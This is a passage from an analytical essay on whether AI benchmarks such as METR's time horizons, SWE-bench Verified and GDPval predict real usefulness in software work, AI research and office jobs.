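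METR considers none of the values robust. Its own software tasks could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol, so it relied on more general evidence. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research.

### Other subjects and less tidy tasks

A time horizon measured on software tasks would be more useful if it also predicted performance in other areas. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to nine existing benchmarks and a different method to data on Tesla's self-driving software.

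| Area | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and mathematics contests | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes | Doubled every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Not directly comparable | Doubled about every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful estimate | Not estimated |

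The software results predicted how fast models were improving at computer use fairly well, but predicted their level of ability very poorly. A model with a software horizon of 100 minutes might have had a computer-use horizon of only one to two and a half minutes. Poor tools may explain part of this gap, since one computer-use benchmark's developers traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks.

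In some areas, length does not predict difficulty well enough for a time horizon to make sense. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would put its horizon at more than 1,000 minutes of video. METR suggests that a longer video doesn't necessarily require more steps of reasoning. Price was no better as a measure of difficulty on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. What a job paid had no significant relation to whether OpenAI's o1 succeeded at it.

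These comparisons are rough because many of the benchmarks have no measured human times, and where METR had only a model's overall score, it assumed the average slope from its software tasks. METR also warns that benchmark tasks are probably easier for models than real work in the same area, because they take little effort to run and score, which makes them easy to train on.

The people METR times are less familiar with a task than someone who does similar work every day. METR compares them to a new employee or freelancer, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do a day's work for an experienced member of staff. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the tasks involve no other agents, rarely require using resources sparingly and seldom penalise mistakes. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.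 This is a fair objection to using the horizon to measure how much of a job a model can do, but a weaker objection to using it to compare models, since the model that does better on these tasks may also do better on messier ones.

METR has started to test this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports results from a new set of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker where the work required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These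 are only two kinds of task, but the results suggest that progress on automatically scored work is a poor predictor of success at open-ended research.

### From passing tests to accepted code

SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used coding benchmarks, contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model changes the project's code, and automated tests check whether the change solves the problem. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or 16% of the whole benchmark, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

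Flawed tests lower scores and leaked problems raise them, so the two errors can partly cancel out without making the score more reliable. A model whose score rises from 80% to 90% may have improved at programming, or it may have memorised the answers a flawed test accepts. This could be one reason SWE-bench Verified predicted METR's software results so poorly in the study by Ho and colleagues.

Passing the tests is also a lower standard than getting a change accepted. The people who maintain a project care whether code is readable, fits the rest of the program and does not break anything the tests miss. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers to review AI solutions that had passed. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for the fact that they also reject some of the original human solutions.

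If every model lost half its successes at this stage, the benchmark would still rank models correctly but overstate how much usable code they write. The ranking would become unreliable if some developers trained their models mainly to pass tests while others also rewarded clear code. A forecaster cannot distinguish these cases from an average acceptance rate, and so needs separate rates for several models.

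Developers can take longer to produce an accepted change with AI than without it. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) covered 246 tasks by 16 developers in projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although they had expected it to save them 24% of their time and believed afterwards that it had saved 20%.

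That result is no longer a good guide to current tools. In a follow-up METR reported in February 2026, developers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New participants took about 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the data probably understate the benefit, because many developers left out tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI. The size of the speed-up is therefore uncertain, and the original trial is a strong reason not to rely on developers' own impressions of it.

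### From code to finished products

Faster coding may not lead to a similar increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads.

A low release figure does not by itself show that coding tests overstate what models can do. Suppose that writing code takes up 36% of the work behind a release, and that design, review and testing take up the rest. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and everything else stays the same, the total time falls to

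0.64 + 0.36/2.8 ≈ 0.77

of what it was, and the team can make about 30% more releases. In this example, the model is exactly as good at coding as its users hoped, but coding was only about a third of the work.

However, the same figures could arise if much of the extra code were poor and developers spent their time repairing or discarding it. The activity figure would then be a bad measure of useful coding. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to follow individual changes and record how many a project accepts, how long each waits for review and how many someone later reverses. If AI-written changes were accepted and kept as often as human ones but waited longer for review, the obstacle would be the review process. If reviewers rejected them more often, the coding score would have failed to predict useful code.

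Downloads are even less directly related to a model's coding ability, because they depend on whether people want the product, how they hear about it and what else is available. A coding benchmark could predict code quality perfectly without predicting demand for an app.

### Research tasks inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how well their models do the work of the companies' own researchers, but outsiders cannot check the underlying records. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether its coding agents succeeded and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. The company left out cases with an unclear outcome.

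In a second report in November, also called *Research acceleration*, OpenAI gave success rates for two lengths of task. The last column below shows the success rates METR's curve would predict on three-hour and six-hour tasks for a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours and a slope of 0.6. That horizon is the lowest of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's researchers probably had a model at least as strong by October.

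| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 | Prediction from METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 76% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 63% |

OpenAI's agents therefore did much worse than the benchmark suggests. Some of the gap may come from how OpenAI and METR measure time. A task that takes METR's contractors three hours might take an OpenAI researcher who knows the code half an hour, so a "three-hour" task at OpenAI could be much harder than one of METR's. Researchers also sometimes give agents unclear instructions or impossible tasks.

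Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar comparison at 80% success. He estimates that agents reach this level on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He notes that METR's contractors may take up to ten times as long as a specialist, but adjusting for this would still leave a three- or fourfold gap. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's trend.

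Success rates on longer tasks suggest faster growth. With the same slope of 0.6, a rise from 23% to 46% in seven months implies that the horizon doubled about every four months, close to the faster estimates of METR's trend. Both findings could be right if agents improved less on short tasks, which largely determine the 80% point. The benchmark would then have predicted the pace of improvement on hard tasks quite well but greatly overstated agents' reliability.

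The kind of research task seems to matter at least as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The tasks in these groups may also differ in length, but the range is so wide that a single success rate for "AI research" would mislead someone trying to predict how an agent would do at one of these jobs. According to the September report, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

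OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers show how much the researchers value the agents, but the developers in METR's first trial also valued a tool that was slowing them down.

### Whole projects and the pace of research

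A research project requires choosing a question, designing experiments and interpreting the results, as well as writing code. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

Two projects are far too few to estimate a success rate, since both would fail a quarter of the time even if half of all such projects were acceptable. Where the agents failed is more informative than how many projects failed. They got through the part that resembles coding benchmarks but failed when experts judged the research as a whole. This agrees with METR's finding that models could not design useful evaluations. "AI research" therefore appears to combine at least two abilities, and a high engineering score is weak evidence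 of good scientific judgement.

METR studied a whole company by examining internal data at Anthropic for 11 weeks. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. But Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public version, so readers must rely heavily on METR's judgement. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs account for much of the acceleration.

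The estimate of progress is also based largely on how quickly Anthropic's models improved on tests, so it is good evidence that scores rose faster but not an independent test of whether those scores predict useful research. To test that, METR would need data on an outcome such as how many of the agents' ideas were used in the next model and improved it.

### GDPval and performance at work

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, is designed to represent paid work more directly. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as preparing a legal document or a financial analysis. Other professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. This avoids some problems of automated tests, because a reviewer can mark down a report that is correct but badly organised.

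A GDPval task gives the model clear instructions and most of the material it needs. An office employee may have to find out what a client wants, notice that a figure is missing or revise a document after a meeting. A model could therefore produce excellent work from a complete brief but do badly when it had to put the brief together itself.

GDPval also partly measures general ability. In Zhu's data, the economic benchmarks correlated with academic ones almost as closely as with each other, so a good GDPval result is weaker evidence of a special aptitude for office work than the benchmark's name suggests. Zhu analysed only benchmark scores, so the study does not show whether a model with a higher GDPval score would improve a firm's output more than a lower-scoring model would.

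An employer could test whether GDPval scores predict results at work by randomly assigning staff to models with clearly different scores, then measuring the time they take, the errors they make and how much of their work clients accept. It should also record the models' general scores, to check whether adding GDPval improves predictions based on those alone. The trial would have to count the time people spend checking a model's work, since a slightly better draft may save little time if someone still has to read every line.

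### Limits that no capability test covers

When a high score is followed by a disappointing result, the category may have been too broad, its tests may have been poor, or something other than the model's ability may have limited the result. The maintainers' rejections and the two failed research projects are mostly evidence about the categories, because people judged the model's own work and found it inadequate. The modest rise in software releases is more ambiguous.

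Computing power is an obvious limit on research. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any earlier month on record, but the company's supply of computing power had also grown, so the increase cannot be credited entirely to better agents. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort. Further gains in coding would then speed up research less and less, even if coding benchmarks still measured coding ability accurately.

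A company's decisions can also have large effects. In the week after OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning experiments on models of that class fell by 59%. The allocation for other models rose by 17%, which made up for most of the loss. No test of Astra's research ability could have predicted the change, because Astra had not become worse at research.
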